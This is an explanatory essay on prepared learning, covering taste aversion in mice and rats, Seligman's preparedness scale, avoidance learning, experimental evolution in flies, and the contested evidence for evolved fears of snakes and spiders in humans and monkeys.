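The researchers gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and injected them with lithium 30 minutes later. Mice that had never tasted the drink developed a strong aversion to it, while mice that had drunk it on four earlier days still preferred it to water. They then recorded from individual neurons in the central amygdala, a deep brain region that receives signals of illness. The new flavour activated 34 per cent of these neurons, against 17 per cent for a familiar flavour and 11 per cent for water.

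Almost all the neurons became less active once the mouse stopped drinking, so they do not simply stay active until the illness arrives. The illness then reactivated the neurons that had responded to the flavour but had little effect on the others. Two days later, the neurons that the illness signal had activated most strongly responded more to the drink than they had at first.

CGRP neurons in the hindbrain carry the illness signal. Activating them with light half an hour after the drink produced an aversion without lithium, but again only to a new flavour. Killing these neurons abolished the selective reactivation and impaired learning. The amygdala's response to familiar flavours had shrunk and become more like its response to water, so illness had less to reactivate.

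The role of the CGRP neurons is well supported because the researchers manipulated them directly, but the link between reactivation and memory is only a correlation across neurons. Zimmerman and colleagues compared the new flavour with water, not a second new flavour, so their results don't show how the brain chooses between two unfamiliar foods. Their 30-minute gap was also much shorter than Smith and Roll's twelve hours.

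Something must mark the flavour neurons until the illness begins. Zimmerman and colleagues found that new flavours activate an enzyme in the amygdala, protein kinase A, for tens of seconds, and they suspect that its after-effects last much longer. *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* (Fleming, Pauli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the signalling chemical acetylcholine also contributes. Cells in the same hindbrain area release it into the amygdala both when a mouse drinks something new and when it later feels ill. In brain slices, acetylcholine made amygdala neurons more responsive for long enough to matter for this kind of learning, and reducing its supply in live animals impaired their learning. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* reports that CGRP neurons are also active during both drinking and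 illness, though different cells are active each time. Silencing CGRP neurons only while the animal drank was enough to prevent an aversion.

Learning about nourishing food may work in a similar way. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) reports a newly described pathway in which specialised neurons trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, linking flavours with nutrients.

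An evolved tendency got in the way of reward in the Brelands' pigs, but in taste aversion it extends the delay over which an animal can learn from a consequence. A rat barely learns to press a lever when the food comes 20 seconds late, yet it learns to refuse a drink when illness follows hours later. Garcia regarded this as a special form of learning belonging to a system for defending the gut. But competition between cues and the effect of familiarity also appear in ordinary conditioning, which suggests that the two kinds of learning share much of their machinery, and that it works over a longer span when the cue is a taste.

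### Ice cream and sauce béarnaise

The same bias can turn people against a food that did not cause their illness. In the late 1970s Ilene Bernstein noticed that children in chemotherapy often turned against foods they had eaten around the time of treatment. She gave some children an unusual ice cream just before their drugs. When she offered it again, they ate less of it than children who had received chemotherapy without the ice cream or no chemotherapy at all. According to American Scientist, Bernstein's group put this to use by giving children a new food before treatment as a scapegoat, and the children's normal diet suffered less.

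Seligman's own illness in 1966 is a less controlled example. About six hours after eating steak with sauce béarnaise he began to vomit, and the sauce still tasted foul to him 13 years later. He developed no aversion to the steak or the white plates. Novelty does not explain the difference between the sauce and the steak, because the sauce had been one of his favourite foods, but its taste may have been more distinctive.

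Seligman soon found out that a stomach flu was going around, so he knew that the sauce had not made him ill, yet it tasted no better to him. This is only one man's recollection, but it fits Garcia's observation that illness makes a flavour disgusting.

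## Preparedness: Seligman's scale from easy to nearly impossible

Seligman got sick after eating the sauce a few weeks before Garcia and Koelling published their experiment. Reports of animals that learned unusually well or unusually badly had been accumulating since the Brelands' paper. Seligman's 1970 article took up both kinds of case and proposed ranking everything an animal can learn on a single scale of difficulty. Domjan names it as one of three influential reviews that, with two edited books, collected and analysed such reports between 1970 and 1973.

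### The definition

Seligman defined an animal's preparedness for a task by how much input it needs before it reliably produces the output that the experimenter counts as learning. The input might be trials, pairings or bits of information, and the output might be drops of saliva, pecks or a refusal to drink. He let experimenters choose any units, as long as they used the same ones along the whole scale.

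| Position on the scale | Input needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instinctive | None: the response appears the first time | A dog salivates when food touches its tongue |
| Prepared | One or a few pairings | A rat connects a taste with illness |
| Unprepared | Many pairings | A rat presses a lever for food |
| Contraprepared | Very many, or the response never appears | A rat connects a light and clicks with illness |

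The scale makes instinct and learning continuous, since an instinct is the case in which the required input is zero. Seligman thought that ethologists had worked mostly at the prepared end and learning theorists mostly in the unprepared middle. Hardly anyone had explored the contraprepared end, or at least published on it.

How prepared an animal is to learn a response is separate from how often it already makes that response. Cats lick themselves all day, but Seligman used licking as one of his examples of a response that reward controls badly. Thorndike had let some of his cats out of the box whenever they licked or scratched themselves. They learned to do it, but over the trials the act shrank to "a mere vestige of a lick or scratch". Other cats had little trouble learning to work loops and latches, which cats don't meet in nature.

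His examples of avoidance learning, in which an animal must act in time to prevent a shock, included pigeons. They readily learn to fly off a perch to avoid a shock but very rarely learn to peck a key to avoid one. Pigeons readily peck a lit key when grain is coming, so the difficulty lies in combining the key and the peck with shock.

Seligman also drew on an experiment with dogs by Dobrzecka, Szwejkowska and Konorski (1966). A metronome ticked in front of the dog and a buzzer sounded behind it, so the signals differed in both type and location. Some dogs had to lift the right leg to one signal and the left leg to the other. Others had to lift a leg to one signal and keep still to the other. The experimenters then swapped the positions of the metronome and the buzzer. The dogs that had learned which leg to lift responded according to where the sound came from, while those that had learned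 whether to lift a leg responded according to which sound it was. All the dogs were working for food, so what they learned about the sounds must have depended on the type of response they had to make.

Seligman extended the scale to human language, which children pick up without careful training. The textbook chapter *Biological Constraints on Learning* describes an older dispute over how they do this. Skinner's followers held that parents shape speech with attention and affection, and Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that children master grammar too quickly and produce sentences they have never heard. Language fits Seligman's definition awkwardly, because he defined preparedness by how much input learning takes, and a child hears an enormous amount of speech before talking well. Language would be prepared only in the sense that the input does not have to come as lessons.

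### What food does to a hamster

Sara Shettleworth, who wrote another of the three reviews, applied the question to responses. In experiments published in 1975, she gave hungry golden hamsters food for doing one of six things. Digging, scrabbling at the wall with the forepaws, and rearing up in the open increased a great deal, while face washing, scratching and scent marking increased little. Hamsters do all six without training, so the small increases did not come from a lack of behavior to reward.

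The obvious explanation is that digging helps a hamster find food and washing doesn't. Shettleworth looked for a more immediate cause by observing how hunger affects the same six activities. The activities that food strengthened easily were those that hamsters already did more when hungry, and she suggested that they make up the species' way of searching for food. Hunger and an unfamiliar cage both reduce grooming, and both were present when she tried to reward it.

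These findings have at least two possible explanations. One is that the match between response and reward matters, so a hamster that cannot learn to wash for food might learn to wash for something else. The other is that grooming is hard to reinforce with any reward, perhaps because it depends on an itch or dirty fur, which a reward does not supply. Pearce, Colwill and Hall found support for the second explanation in 1978, when they rewarded rats with food for scratching. The rats scratched for food much more successfully when they wore a collar that irritated the neck.

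The collar experiment suggests that animals sometimes fail to perform a rewarded action even though they have learned that it brings the reward. A hamster could know that washing brings food and still not wash, because expecting food makes it dig. The explanation for the Brelands' pigs is similar.

### What fear does to a rat

The standard theory before 1970 held that animals learn avoidance in two stages. An animal first learns by Pavlovian conditioning to fear a signal that comes before shock. Then any response that turns off the signal brings relief, and the relief reinforces the response. In this theory it does not matter which response turns off the signal, so an animal should learn to press a lever as easily as it learns to run.

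Robert Bolles pointed out in 1970 that rats learn some responses to avoid shock much more easily than others. They learn to jump out of a box where they have been shocked after one or a few trials. They take around 40 trials to learn to run back and forth between two compartments, where they must always run to a place that was recently dangerous. Pressing a lever to avoid shock is far harder for them to learn. D'Amato and Schiff reported in 1964 that about half of their rats showed little sign of having learned it after more than a thousand trials. Lever pressing is well within rats' abilities, since they learn to do it for food within a session or so. Bolles had also tested three responses in a running wheel. Rats learned to avoid shock by running, learned more slowly to avoid it by turning round, and did not learn to avoid it by standing on their hind legs.

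Bolles argued that animals must already have defences that work the first time they are attacked, because a mouse that needed several attacks to learn to run would die in the first, and owls give no warning before they strike. He called these defences species-specific defence reactions. In rats they are chiefly freezing, fleeing and fighting. The review *Avoidance learning* presents his theory as a response to the failures of the two-stage account.

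In this theory, fear first limits the animal to its defence reactions. If the one it tries does not prevent the shock, the shock suppresses that reaction and the animal tries another, keeping to the first that works. A rat in a box with an exit soon settles on fleeing, but a rat with only a lever mostly freezes, and none of its defence reactions looks much like pressing a lever.

The evidence supports the narrowing of the repertoire better than it supports the second step. In one set of experiments, animals had to jump a hurdle to escape a frightening signal, and several changes of procedure left them no better at it than control animals. Punishing them for immobility on a single trial at the start improved their performance, as Bolles would have expected. But he and Riley reported in 1973 that freezing depended mainly on how recently a shock had come, and very little on whether freezing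 prevented shocks or produced them. If consequences barely control freezing, they are unlikely to be what removes it. A learning textbook on Perlego calls the theory a "rather rough account" of how evolution might constrain learning, which seems fair.

### The argument against general laws

Many psychologists took these findings as a case against general laws of learning. The argument has three parts:

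1. Some associations are much easier to learn than others.
2. The easy ones are those that were useful to the animal's ancestors.
3. Therefore no general laws of learning exist, only particular abilities that evolved for particular problems.

In the summary of his article, Seligman wrote more cautiously that the laws of learning "may vary with preparedness" and that different mechanisms may underlie different parts of the scale. Timberlake traces the dispute between general and species-centred approaches back more than a century, so the 1970s argument partly continued an older one.

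Some associations can be far harder to learn than others. Carter (2016), in *"Prepared learning" in bats*, describes an experiment by Stich and Winter with *Glossophaga*, a bat that feeds at flowers. Each bat had to choose between two very different shapes, one of which always gave food, while the experimenters swapped the shapes from side to side. These bats learn a rewarded location at once, but they needed more than 5,000 trials to choose the correct shape 85 per cent of the time, because they could not ignore which side the food had been on. They lost what they had learned when they were tested in a new room.

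Bats that catch insects show the reverse. A Natterer's bat once accidentally slid into a round white bowl of mealworms. The researcher Björn Siemers later offered it the same bowl, now empty, and a square bowl of audibly rustling mealworms. The bat attacked the empty round bowl 20 times and the square one twice. This was only one bat, but Hulgard and Ratcliffe later trained four more Natterer's bats with foam shapes, and all four learned.

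The two tasks differed, and Carter notes that nobody had run one design across many bat species. The 5,000 trials also measure how long the bats took to learn about shape when it competed with place, which is harder than learning about shape alone. Trial counts anywhere on the scale call for similar caution, because they depend on how strong the cue and the consequence are and, for a response, on how often the animal makes it. The crossover designs with taste and shock are better evidence than any count because they cancel some of these differences. Together, the experiments still leave little doubt about the first premise.

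The charge of circularity applies to the claim that differences in ease of learning follow ancestral usefulness. A writer might say that a rat learns quickly to associate taste with illness because it is prepared to, then cite the quick learning as the evidence that it is prepared. Seligman's definition is not itself circular, since it only specifies how to measure ease of learning. The reasoning becomes circular when a writer uses that measurement to explain why the learning is easy.

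Adding that the association was useful to the animal's ancestors helps only if someone can say beforehand which associations those were. This is difficult because reasonable arguments can lead to opposite predictions, as they do for the flower bats. These bats use shape to identify flowers and find the opening, and Carter notes that some flowers evolved shapes that signal to bats. A biologist who knew only that would have predicted that the bats learn shapes very well. York Winter's hypothesis predicts the opposite. Because flowers stay in place and insects don't, it holds that flower-feeders should learn places and hunters should learn the look or sound of prey. His hypothesis fits the results and also makes predictions for species nobody has tested, which makes it much better than an explanation made up afterwards.

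The contraprepared end of the scale is even harder to explain by usefulness. Rats' ancestors never encountered levers that prevented shocks, so natural selection cannot have acted against that association in particular. Bolles's theory treats the failure to learn it as a by-product of freezing, which selection did favour because it was useful. On this account, freezing interferes with avoiding the shock only because psychologists design the box to require a lever press.

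Burns and Saltz (2024), in *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, got mixed results when they compared two fruit fly species that split from a common ancestor less than half a million years ago. *Drosophila simulans* lives on many fruits, while *D. sechellia* lives almost entirely on noni, which is toxic to other flies. The researchers let each fly choose between plain and noni-flavoured food, or between striped and zigzag patterns. They then added bitter quinine to one option, and finally offered the choice again without it.

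*D. sechellia* learned to avoid the food that had contained quinine, as predicted. It also learned to approach the pattern that had come with quinine, which nobody had predicted and which has no obvious use. *D. simulans* showed no learning in either test, though in another laboratory it had learned to avoid odours paired with shock. The difference between the species depended on the kind of cue, so neither species is simply the better learner. The results do not yet show whether each difference was useful.

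**Does it follow that there are no general laws?** No, even if both premises are true. A single law can produce the whole of Seligman's scale. Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, each pairing with a single cue closes a fraction *a* of the gap between the association's strength, *V*, and 1. After *n* pairings,

*V* = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

If an experimenter counts an association as learned once *V* reaches 0.85, the number of pairings needed is *n* = ln(0.15) / ln(1 − *a*).

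| *a*, the fraction of the gap closed per pairing | Pairings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.1 | about 18 |
| 0.01 | about 190 |
| 0.0004 | about 4,700 |

The equation is the same in every row, though the first row looks like taste aversion and the last like a flower bat learning about shapes. Alexandra Logue argued in detail for this kind of view in a 1979 review, to which Seligman later referred his readers. She examined the supposedly special features of taste aversion and concluded that most of the differences were of degree and did not require new laws. More recently, *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* takes up the same idea, treating prepared learning as the tuning of a shared associative mechanism to different conditions.

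But one adjustable number is not enough. If the same *a* governed forgetting, an association that formed in one trial would all but disappear after a single harmless experience. Learned taste aversions do fade when a rat keeps tasting the food without falling ill, but usually not that fast. The rule needs a separate rate for losing an association and another number for the delay it can span. Each addition makes the claim of a general law easier to defend but less interesting, because with enough free numbers for each pair of events, the law would just be a list of what animals happen to learn.

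A better test is to look for results that change direction, which no change in learning speed can produce. The best candidate is the finding that a salty taste helped pigeons learn about blue water, the reverse of overshadowing. Even that may not need a new law. Durlach and Rescorla proposed in 1980, for odours and tastes, that the rat links the odour with the taste and the taste with illness, so the odour gets its effect through the taste. When they later weakened the taste aversion, the odour aversion weakened too.

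### One scale, several causes

Another weakness of the preparedness scale is that it gives the same score to failures that have little in common. Face washing for food, lever pressing to avoid shock and connecting a click with illness all belong at the contraprepared end. But hunger probably suppresses the hamster's washing, fear leaves the rat frozen beside its lever, and the rat that hears a click before it falls ill seems to learn little or nothing about the click. The score does not indicate whether an experimenter would need to supply an itch, use a response closer to fleeing, or give many more pairings to get round the failure.

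In their 1971 review, Paul Rozin and James Kalat argued that natural selection shapes learning, as it shapes teeth or wings, to suit the particular problem, so an ability that evolved for choosing food might well have properties that other learning lacks. This is a stronger claim than Seligman's, because a scale that measures only the speed of learning would miss most of those differences. In a 1983 retrospective, Domjan and Bennett Galef thought that the study of constraints had produced too many isolated oddities. They wanted psychologists to compare related species that live differently and unrelated species that live alike, and to work out predictions before testing them.

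Rozin and Kalat's position is compatible with different kinds of learning sharing the same mechanisms at a lower level. Similarly, all cells build proteins by the same process, but the proteins form nerve in one place and muscle in another. Whether there are general laws of learning may therefore depend on whether the question is about changes inside a neuron or a rat's choice of food. The two sides in the 1970s debate were often talking about different levels.

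Seligman's article had more than 300 citations by 1980, but he wrote that year, "I count the article a failure." He had hoped that researchers would look for differences between species, niches and stimuli, but they mostly kept looking for similarities and cited him in passing.

### When evolution should favour a bias

To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers need to know an animal's evolutionary history without inferring it from what the animal learns. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens created that history themselves in fruit flies, which produce a new generation in a couple of weeks. Dunlap said in a 2014 interview with the University of Missouri–St. Louis that before their study, explanations of prepared learning were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", meaning explaining results in hindsight.

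In the theory they tested, the advantage of learning depends on reliability. If a fly must choose between two places to lay its eggs, only one of them safe, it can either follow an inborn preference or learn from experience. A fly that always picks the same kind of place is right with probability *f*, the share of generations in which that kind is safe. A fly that learns is right with probability *r*, the chance that its own experience points to the safe place. In this simplest version, learning is better when *r* is greater than *f*. If learning itself reduces fitness, *r* must exceed *f* by a larger margin. When *r* is 0.8, for example, an inborn preference does better if *f* is 0.9, but learning does better if *f* is 0.5. In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, the thesis from which the work came, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reports a 30-generation experiment on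 these two variables. The interaction between them determined whether learning or its absence evolved.

Bolles's predators are an extreme case. An animal that dies in its first encounter with a predator cannot learn from it, however regular the world is, so selection should favour a defence that needs no practice.

A bias towards one cue should evolve when two cues differ in reliability. In the main experiment, flies encountered egg-laying sites that differed in both colour and odour, one of which contained quinine. The flies later chose where to lay, and those that laid on the wrong kind of site left no offspring. Carter describes four "worlds", in each of which ten populations evolved for 40 generations. In two worlds, one cue always went with the quinine and the other did so only half the time, which is chance level with two sites. Both cues were reliable in the third world, and neither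 was in the fourth.

The table gives the chance that each of three imaginary flies chooses correctly. The third fly weighs both cues equally and picks at random when they conflict.

| World | Follows odour | Follows colour | Weighs both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only odour reliable | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Only colour reliable | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both reliable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither reliable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

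In the first world, a fly that learns about colour as readily as about odour makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time, so selection should strengthen learning about odour and weaken learning about colour. In the last two worlds, neither cue has an advantage, so reliability alone gives no reason for a bias. The same reasoning suggests when a species should become contraprepared rather than unprepared. The two events must occur together repeatedly without a useful connection, and learning to associate them must harm the animal. A rat that linked nausea to whatever it had last seen would often give up safe places and go on eating the poison. But if the two events never occurred together in the species' past, selection could not have acted against the association. *Experimental Evolution and Mechanisms for Prepared Learning* (2022) states the general prediction in terms of how reliably a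 stimulus has predicted reward over a lineage's history.

The flies evolved as predicted. Where only odour was reliable, they became better at connecting odour with quinine and worse at connecting colour with it. The bias was reversed where only colour was reliable. Dunlap and Stephens had fixed the history 40 generations earlier, so they could not have chosen it to fit the result. The experiment shows that differences in reliability are enough to produce prepared learning quickly. It can't show that rats acquired their bias about taste in this way, but it makes that explanation much more plausible.

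It also doesn't show exactly what evolved. Quinine was the only consequence, so the flies might have become more sensitive to odour as a signal for anything, not just for something bitter. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a second consequence, as with Garcia and Koelling's rats. Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut during the pandemic, so the test would probably require breeding the flies again.

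## Prepared fears: the evidence on snakes, spiders and phobias

Dunlap and Stephens knew which cue had been reliable for their flies' ancestors because they had chosen it. Nobody can choose a history for people, but Seligman thought human phobias might be a case of preparedness. Seligman, in *Phobias and Preparedness* (1971, republished 2016), listed several ways in which phobias differ from the fears that psychologists produce in the laboratory. His explanation, that phobias are prepared Pavlovian fears, makes four predictions:

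1. People learn prepared fears quickly, often from one bad experience.
2. These fears resist extinction, so they persist when the feared object keeps turning up and nothing bad happens.
3. They resist reasoning. Telling people that they are safe does not help much.
4. They concern dangers that human ancestors faced, such as snakes, and not recent ones, such as guns.

Researchers first tested the fourth prediction on psychiatric patients. Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, describe three studies, with 69 cases in London, 88 in Sri Lanka and 49 in Scotland. Raters scored the object of each patient's fear from 1 (unlikely ever to have endangered people before modern technology) to 5 (probably dangerous under most circumstances). Most phobias scored 4 or 5. But the raters had to guess what was dangerous in prehistory, and they presumably knew which phobias are common,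 so hindsight could have influenced their scores. The scores also don't show how the patients acquired their fears.

### Snakes and flowers

In a 1975 experiment, the Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman and his colleagues showed volunteers a picture for eight seconds and gave them an electric shock as it disappeared. Each volunteer had helped set the shock to a level that was uncomfortable but not painful. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. They then showed the picture ten more times without shocks. Volunteers who had received a shock after a picture of a snake kept responding more than volunteers who had been shown the snake and given the shock separately. A single pairing produced this difference, whereas five pairings with a picture of a house did not.

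A shock can make people more nervous about any snake, so Öhman's group changed the design in 1976. Each volunteer saw two pictures, one that came before a shock and one that never did. Some volunteers saw frightening pictures, such as a snake and a spider, and others saw harmless ones, such as a mushroom and a flower. The researchers subtracted each person's response to the picture never paired with a shock from their response to the other. In two experiments, this difference lasted longer after the shocks stopped if the pictures showed snakes and spiders.

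But both groups had learned the difference equally fast while they were receiving shocks. In a 1987 review, the psychologist Richard McNally treated such results as a problem for Seligman's theory, according to Cook and Mineka's *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989). Öhman and Mineka reply that people learn to associate any picture with a shock so quickly that they could not have learned faster with snakes. This may explain why the experiments found no difference, but it isn't evidence that people learn about snakes faster. The best human evidence for the first prediction remains the single-pairing result from 1975.

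People might also learn faster or more lastingly about snakes only because pictures of snakes are striking. As with taste and illness, the best test is to change the consequence. In 1978 Öhman, Fredrikson and Hugdahl used pictures to warn some volunteers that they would soon have to react quickly to a signal, with no shock involved. After the pictures stopped predicting the signal, these volunteers continued to distinguish between flowers and mushrooms more than between snakes and spiders. When the pictures had warned of a shock instead, the result was reversed.

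This resembles Garcia and Koelling's crossover, but it is less convincing. LoLordo and Droungas pointed out that the volunteers in the reaction task showed little sign of distinguishing the pictures during training. Öhman and Mineka answer that eight training trials may have been too few for learning to show, and that the later difference must have come from something the volunteers had learned. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for the crossover is a small difference in the first few extinction trials.

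### How large is the effect?

In 2018 Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of whether responses to snakes and spiders resist extinction. Only 10 of the 27 tests in their table were statistically significant. They concluded that the effect replicates poorly, and suggested that journals might have published the early successes and not the failures.

Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objected to counting successes without considering sample sizes, because a small study will usually miss a weak effect even if it is real. After he corrected a few entries, 11 of 26 tests were significant. He then looked at how small the significant p-values were. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if no effect exists. Without a real effect or selective reporting, significant p-values should be spread evenly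 between 0 and 0.05, while a real effect produces more very small ones. The 11 values were concentrated near zero, so selective reporting alone probably did not produce them.

The effect he estimated is small, though. Across all the studies, it accounted for about 3.5 per cent of the variation in people's responses, excluding variation due to other factors in the analysis. Without the studies from Öhman's group, the figure was 1.2 per cent. A study would need between 100 and 230 volunteers to detect an effect that small four times out of five, depending on how strongly people's responses to the two pictures are correlated. The median study had 54 volunteers, which gave it a 27 to 54 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

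The most worrying pattern in Del Giudice's list is that the significant results come mostly from the early studies. All eight usable tests from 1975 to 1981, by Öhman and his collaborators, were significant, but only three of the 18 later ones were. Del Giudice first estimated the studies' average chance of a significant result at 71 per cent, but the estimate fell to 31 per cent when he removed the two smallest p-values. Even at 71 per cent, eight tests in a row would all be significant only about 6 per cent of the time. Öhman's procedure may have been better than other people's, but selective reporting probably made the early results look stronger than they were.

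Öhman and Mineka had defended the effect in 2001 by criticising the failed replications. Their criticism of the one by Merckelbach and colleagues is fair. The volunteers hardly learned to respond to any of the pictures, so the experiment could not show whether learning about snakes lasts longer. But Öhman and Mineka's list of successful replications includes Dawson and colleagues' 1986 study, in which the relevant test gave a p-value of 0.08, and six experiments by Cook, Hodes and Lang, which gave a combined p-value of 0.27 with 292 people. Some of those six used a loud noise instead of a shock, so the combined figure may hide an effect specific to shock.

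The second prediction therefore has some support, though Del Giudice thinks the effect may be too weak to explain phobias. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* (2021) surveyed people who handle real snakes and found that those who had been bitten scored lower on fear of snakes than those who had not. This also fits poorly with the idea that one bad experience can easily create the fear, although people who fear snakes probably avoid working with them, which could produce the same result. The researchers suggest that earlier harmless encounters protect people from the fear, much as earlier harmless meals weaken a rat's taste aversion.

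### Telling people that the shocks are over

To test the third prediction, experimenters tell volunteers that they will receive no more shocks, and often remove the electrodes. *Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning* (Luck and Lipp, 2016) reviews these experiments. In 1977, Hugdahl and Öhman found that the instruction abolished the learned response to circles and triangles but not to snakes and spiders. In 2002, Lipp and Edwards reported a similar difference, using flowers and mushrooms as the harmless pictures.

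However, the two experiments found resistance to the instruction in different measurements. Skin conductance tends to rise once in the first few seconds after a picture appears, when the person notices it, and again shortly before the shock is due. Hugdahl and Öhman found resistance only in the first response. In the second, the shapes kept their effect but the snakes and spiders lost theirs. Lipp and Edwards found resistance only in the second response. An experimenter who can count either response as support has two chances to confirm the prediction.

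Cook, Hodes and Lang found no resistance to instruction in either skin conductance or heart rate when they used snakes, spiders and a shock. Mertens, Raes and De Houwer, in *Can prepared fear conditioning result from verbal instructions?*, cite McNally's 1987 review among the sources showing that such resistance is hard to replicate. They also point to a flaw in the usual design, in which one group sees only snakes and spiders and another sees only harmless pictures. The first group may become more anxious, and anxiety can affect learning.

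Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *"Prepared" fear or socio-cultural learning?*, avoided this flaw by comparing each person's responses to different kinds of pictures. In the first experiment, the instruction eliminated learned responses to pointed guns. The second found inconclusive signs that responses to snakes and spiders persisted despite the instruction. The third used snakes, spiders and guns, and the instruction reduced responses to all of them, with no difference between ancient and modern dangers.

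Fears of ancestral dangers aren't the only ones that resist reasoning. In the 1960s, Bridger and Mandel paired neutral signals with a shock so painful that about a tenth of their volunteers refused to continue. Some of those who stayed kept responding to the signal after the experimenters told them the shocks were over. A person who panics at a spider while knowing it is harmless might therefore have a very strong fear rather than a prepared one. The prediction that prepared fears resist reasoning has the weakest support of the four.

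### Guns and electrical outlets

Everyone in these experiments had heard that snakes are dangerous, so a lasting response to snakes could come from culture as easily as from evolution. Guns and faulty wiring are also known to be dangerous, but they are too recent for natural selection to have prepared people to fear them.

In 1981, Hugdahl and Kärker compared snakes and spiders with electrical outlets and geometric shapes. All the volunteers learned, but the response to snakes and spiders lasted longest, a result that only just reached significance with 45 people. Cook, Hodes and Lang compared snakes with guns, using a loud noise as the unpleasant event. People associate noise with guns more than with snakes, yet the response to snakes lasted longer. But it did not last significantly longer than the response to household objects in the same experiment, which makes the result harder to interpret.

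Hugdahl and Johnsen got a different result in 1989 by varying which way the snake or gun pointed. A gun pointing at the viewer followed by a loud noise produced as strong a response as a snake pointing at the viewer followed by a shock. Öhman and Mineka doubt that this was learning, because volunteers who heard the noise only after a gun pointing to the side still responded more to the gun pointing at them. The noise may just have made them more sensitive to a frightening picture.

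That is a good point about the experiment, but Öhman and Mineka add that real learned associations with pointed guns would not damage their theory much, because a strong cultural history might give guns access to the same fear system. If culture can make modern dangers frightening enough to act like ancient ones, comparisons with guns can support the fourth prediction but can hardly refute it.

### Monkeys at the cinema

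Rhesus monkeys caught in India feared snakes intensely, but monkeys raised at the University of Wisconsin, where experimenters could control what they saw, did not. Susan Mineka and Michael Cook suspected that wild monkeys learn this fear from each other, since few would survive learning it from a cobra bite. When laboratory monkeys watched a wild-reared monkey react to a snake, they became nearly as afraid as the monkey they had watched. About eight minutes of watching was enough, and the fear had not weakened three months later.

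To find out whether monkeys would learn to fear any object by watching other monkeys react to it with fear, Cook and Mineka filmed two frightened monkeys facing a live snake and a large toy one. They then edited the film so that the same monkeys seemed to be reacting to either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory monkeys each watched one of the two versions over 12 sessions. Before and after these sessions, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or some flowers to get food. The experimenters recorded how long it took and how often it showed signs of fear, such as grimacing or clutching the cage.

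The monkeys that had watched the snake version became slow to reach over a toy snake and showed more fear of it. Those that had watched the flower version reached over flowers as quickly as over wooden blocks. In a second experiment, 20 monkeys watched films of a monkey that feared either a toy crocodile or a toy rabbit and calmly reached over the other. The observers learned to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit.

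The monkeys that saw another monkey fear the rabbit also saw the crocodile many times on the same film but did not become afraid of it, so watching a frightened monkey was not enough to make them fear crocodiles. In another experiment, monkeys learned to use flowers as a signal for food about as readily as toy snakes. Snakes were better signals for another monkey's fear but not for food, so their advantage does not come from being easier to notice in general.

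These experiments support Seligman's first prediction better than any of the human ones, because the monkeys learned one fear and not the other from watching identical behaviour. They also support the fourth, since the observers had never seen a snake, flower, crocodile or rabbit before. They don't test the second, because the monkeys never acquired a fear of flowers whose persistence could be compared with that of their fear of snakes, and the last test came only two to five days after the final film.

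Graham Davey, a critic of preparedness theory, pointed out that all the frightened behaviour in the edited films was originally a reaction to snakes. Some monkeys give different alarms for different predators, so the observer monkeys may have recognised a reaction to snakes and found it irrelevant to flowers. Öhman and Mineka reply that nobody has found such a system in rhesus monkeys, and that an inborn link between one kind of alarm and snakes would itself be evidence that evolution played a part. Filming a monkey that was afraid of something other than a snake would test Davey's objection.

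The crocodile result may also not reflect a threat the monkeys' ancestors faced. Cook and Mineka concede that there is little direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on rhesus monkeys. Wild-reared monkeys did fear the toy crocodile, but they might have generalised their fear of snakes to it.

### Expectation, culture and attention

Davey offered a different explanation of the human experiments, called expectancy bias. In his view, people come to the laboratory already expecting bad things to follow snakes and spiders. They keep responding after the shocks stop because they still expect them, so no special way of learning is needed. This would explain why the difference appeared in extinction and not in training, when everyone had good reason to expect a shock.

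Several experiments fit this idea. In 1978 Hugdahl told some volunteers that a shock would sometimes follow a picture, but never gave them one. If the picture showed a snake or spider, their response persisted even after they were told that no shocks would come. Mertens and colleagues found that volunteers acquired responses to snakes and spiders faster, but only when they had been warned about a shock and never received it. Mertens and colleagues had expected real shocks to strengthen the effect, which should happen if it depends on a system that learns from experience. In their other experiment, however, warnings worked equally well for snakes, spiders, birds and butterflies.

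Tomarken, Mineka and Cook tested people's expectations more directly in 1989. They showed volunteers 72 pictures of snakes or spiders, flowers and mushrooms, each followed by a shock, a tone or nothing. The outcomes were random, so a shock followed each kind of picture a third of the time. People who were afraid of snakes or spiders greatly overestimated how often a shock had followed them, but judged the other combinations of picture and outcome fairly accurately. People with little fear showed a weaker and less consistent bias.

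Later experiments also used pictures of damaged electrical outlets or weapons. At the start, people expected shocks to follow these as well as snakes or spiders. By the end, the bias persisted only for snakes or spiders, even among people chosen for their fear of outlets. Öhman and Mineka take this as evidence of an evolved difference. An expectancy account has to explain why experience corrected only the bias for outlets and weapons.

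News of recent attacks can produce the same bias for a modern weapon that evolution was supposed to have produced for snakes. Volunteers in one study did not usually overestimate how often a shock followed a picture of a man holding a knife. They did after an attacker who threatened victims with a knife had been at large near their campus, and after a highly publicised fatal stabbing. This study and Luck and colleagues' finding that instructions worked equally well for snakes and guns are the best evidence for a cultural explanation. Culture cannot explain the Wisconsin monkeys, but a monkey's inborn bias doesn't show that a student's response to a picture of a snake has the same source.

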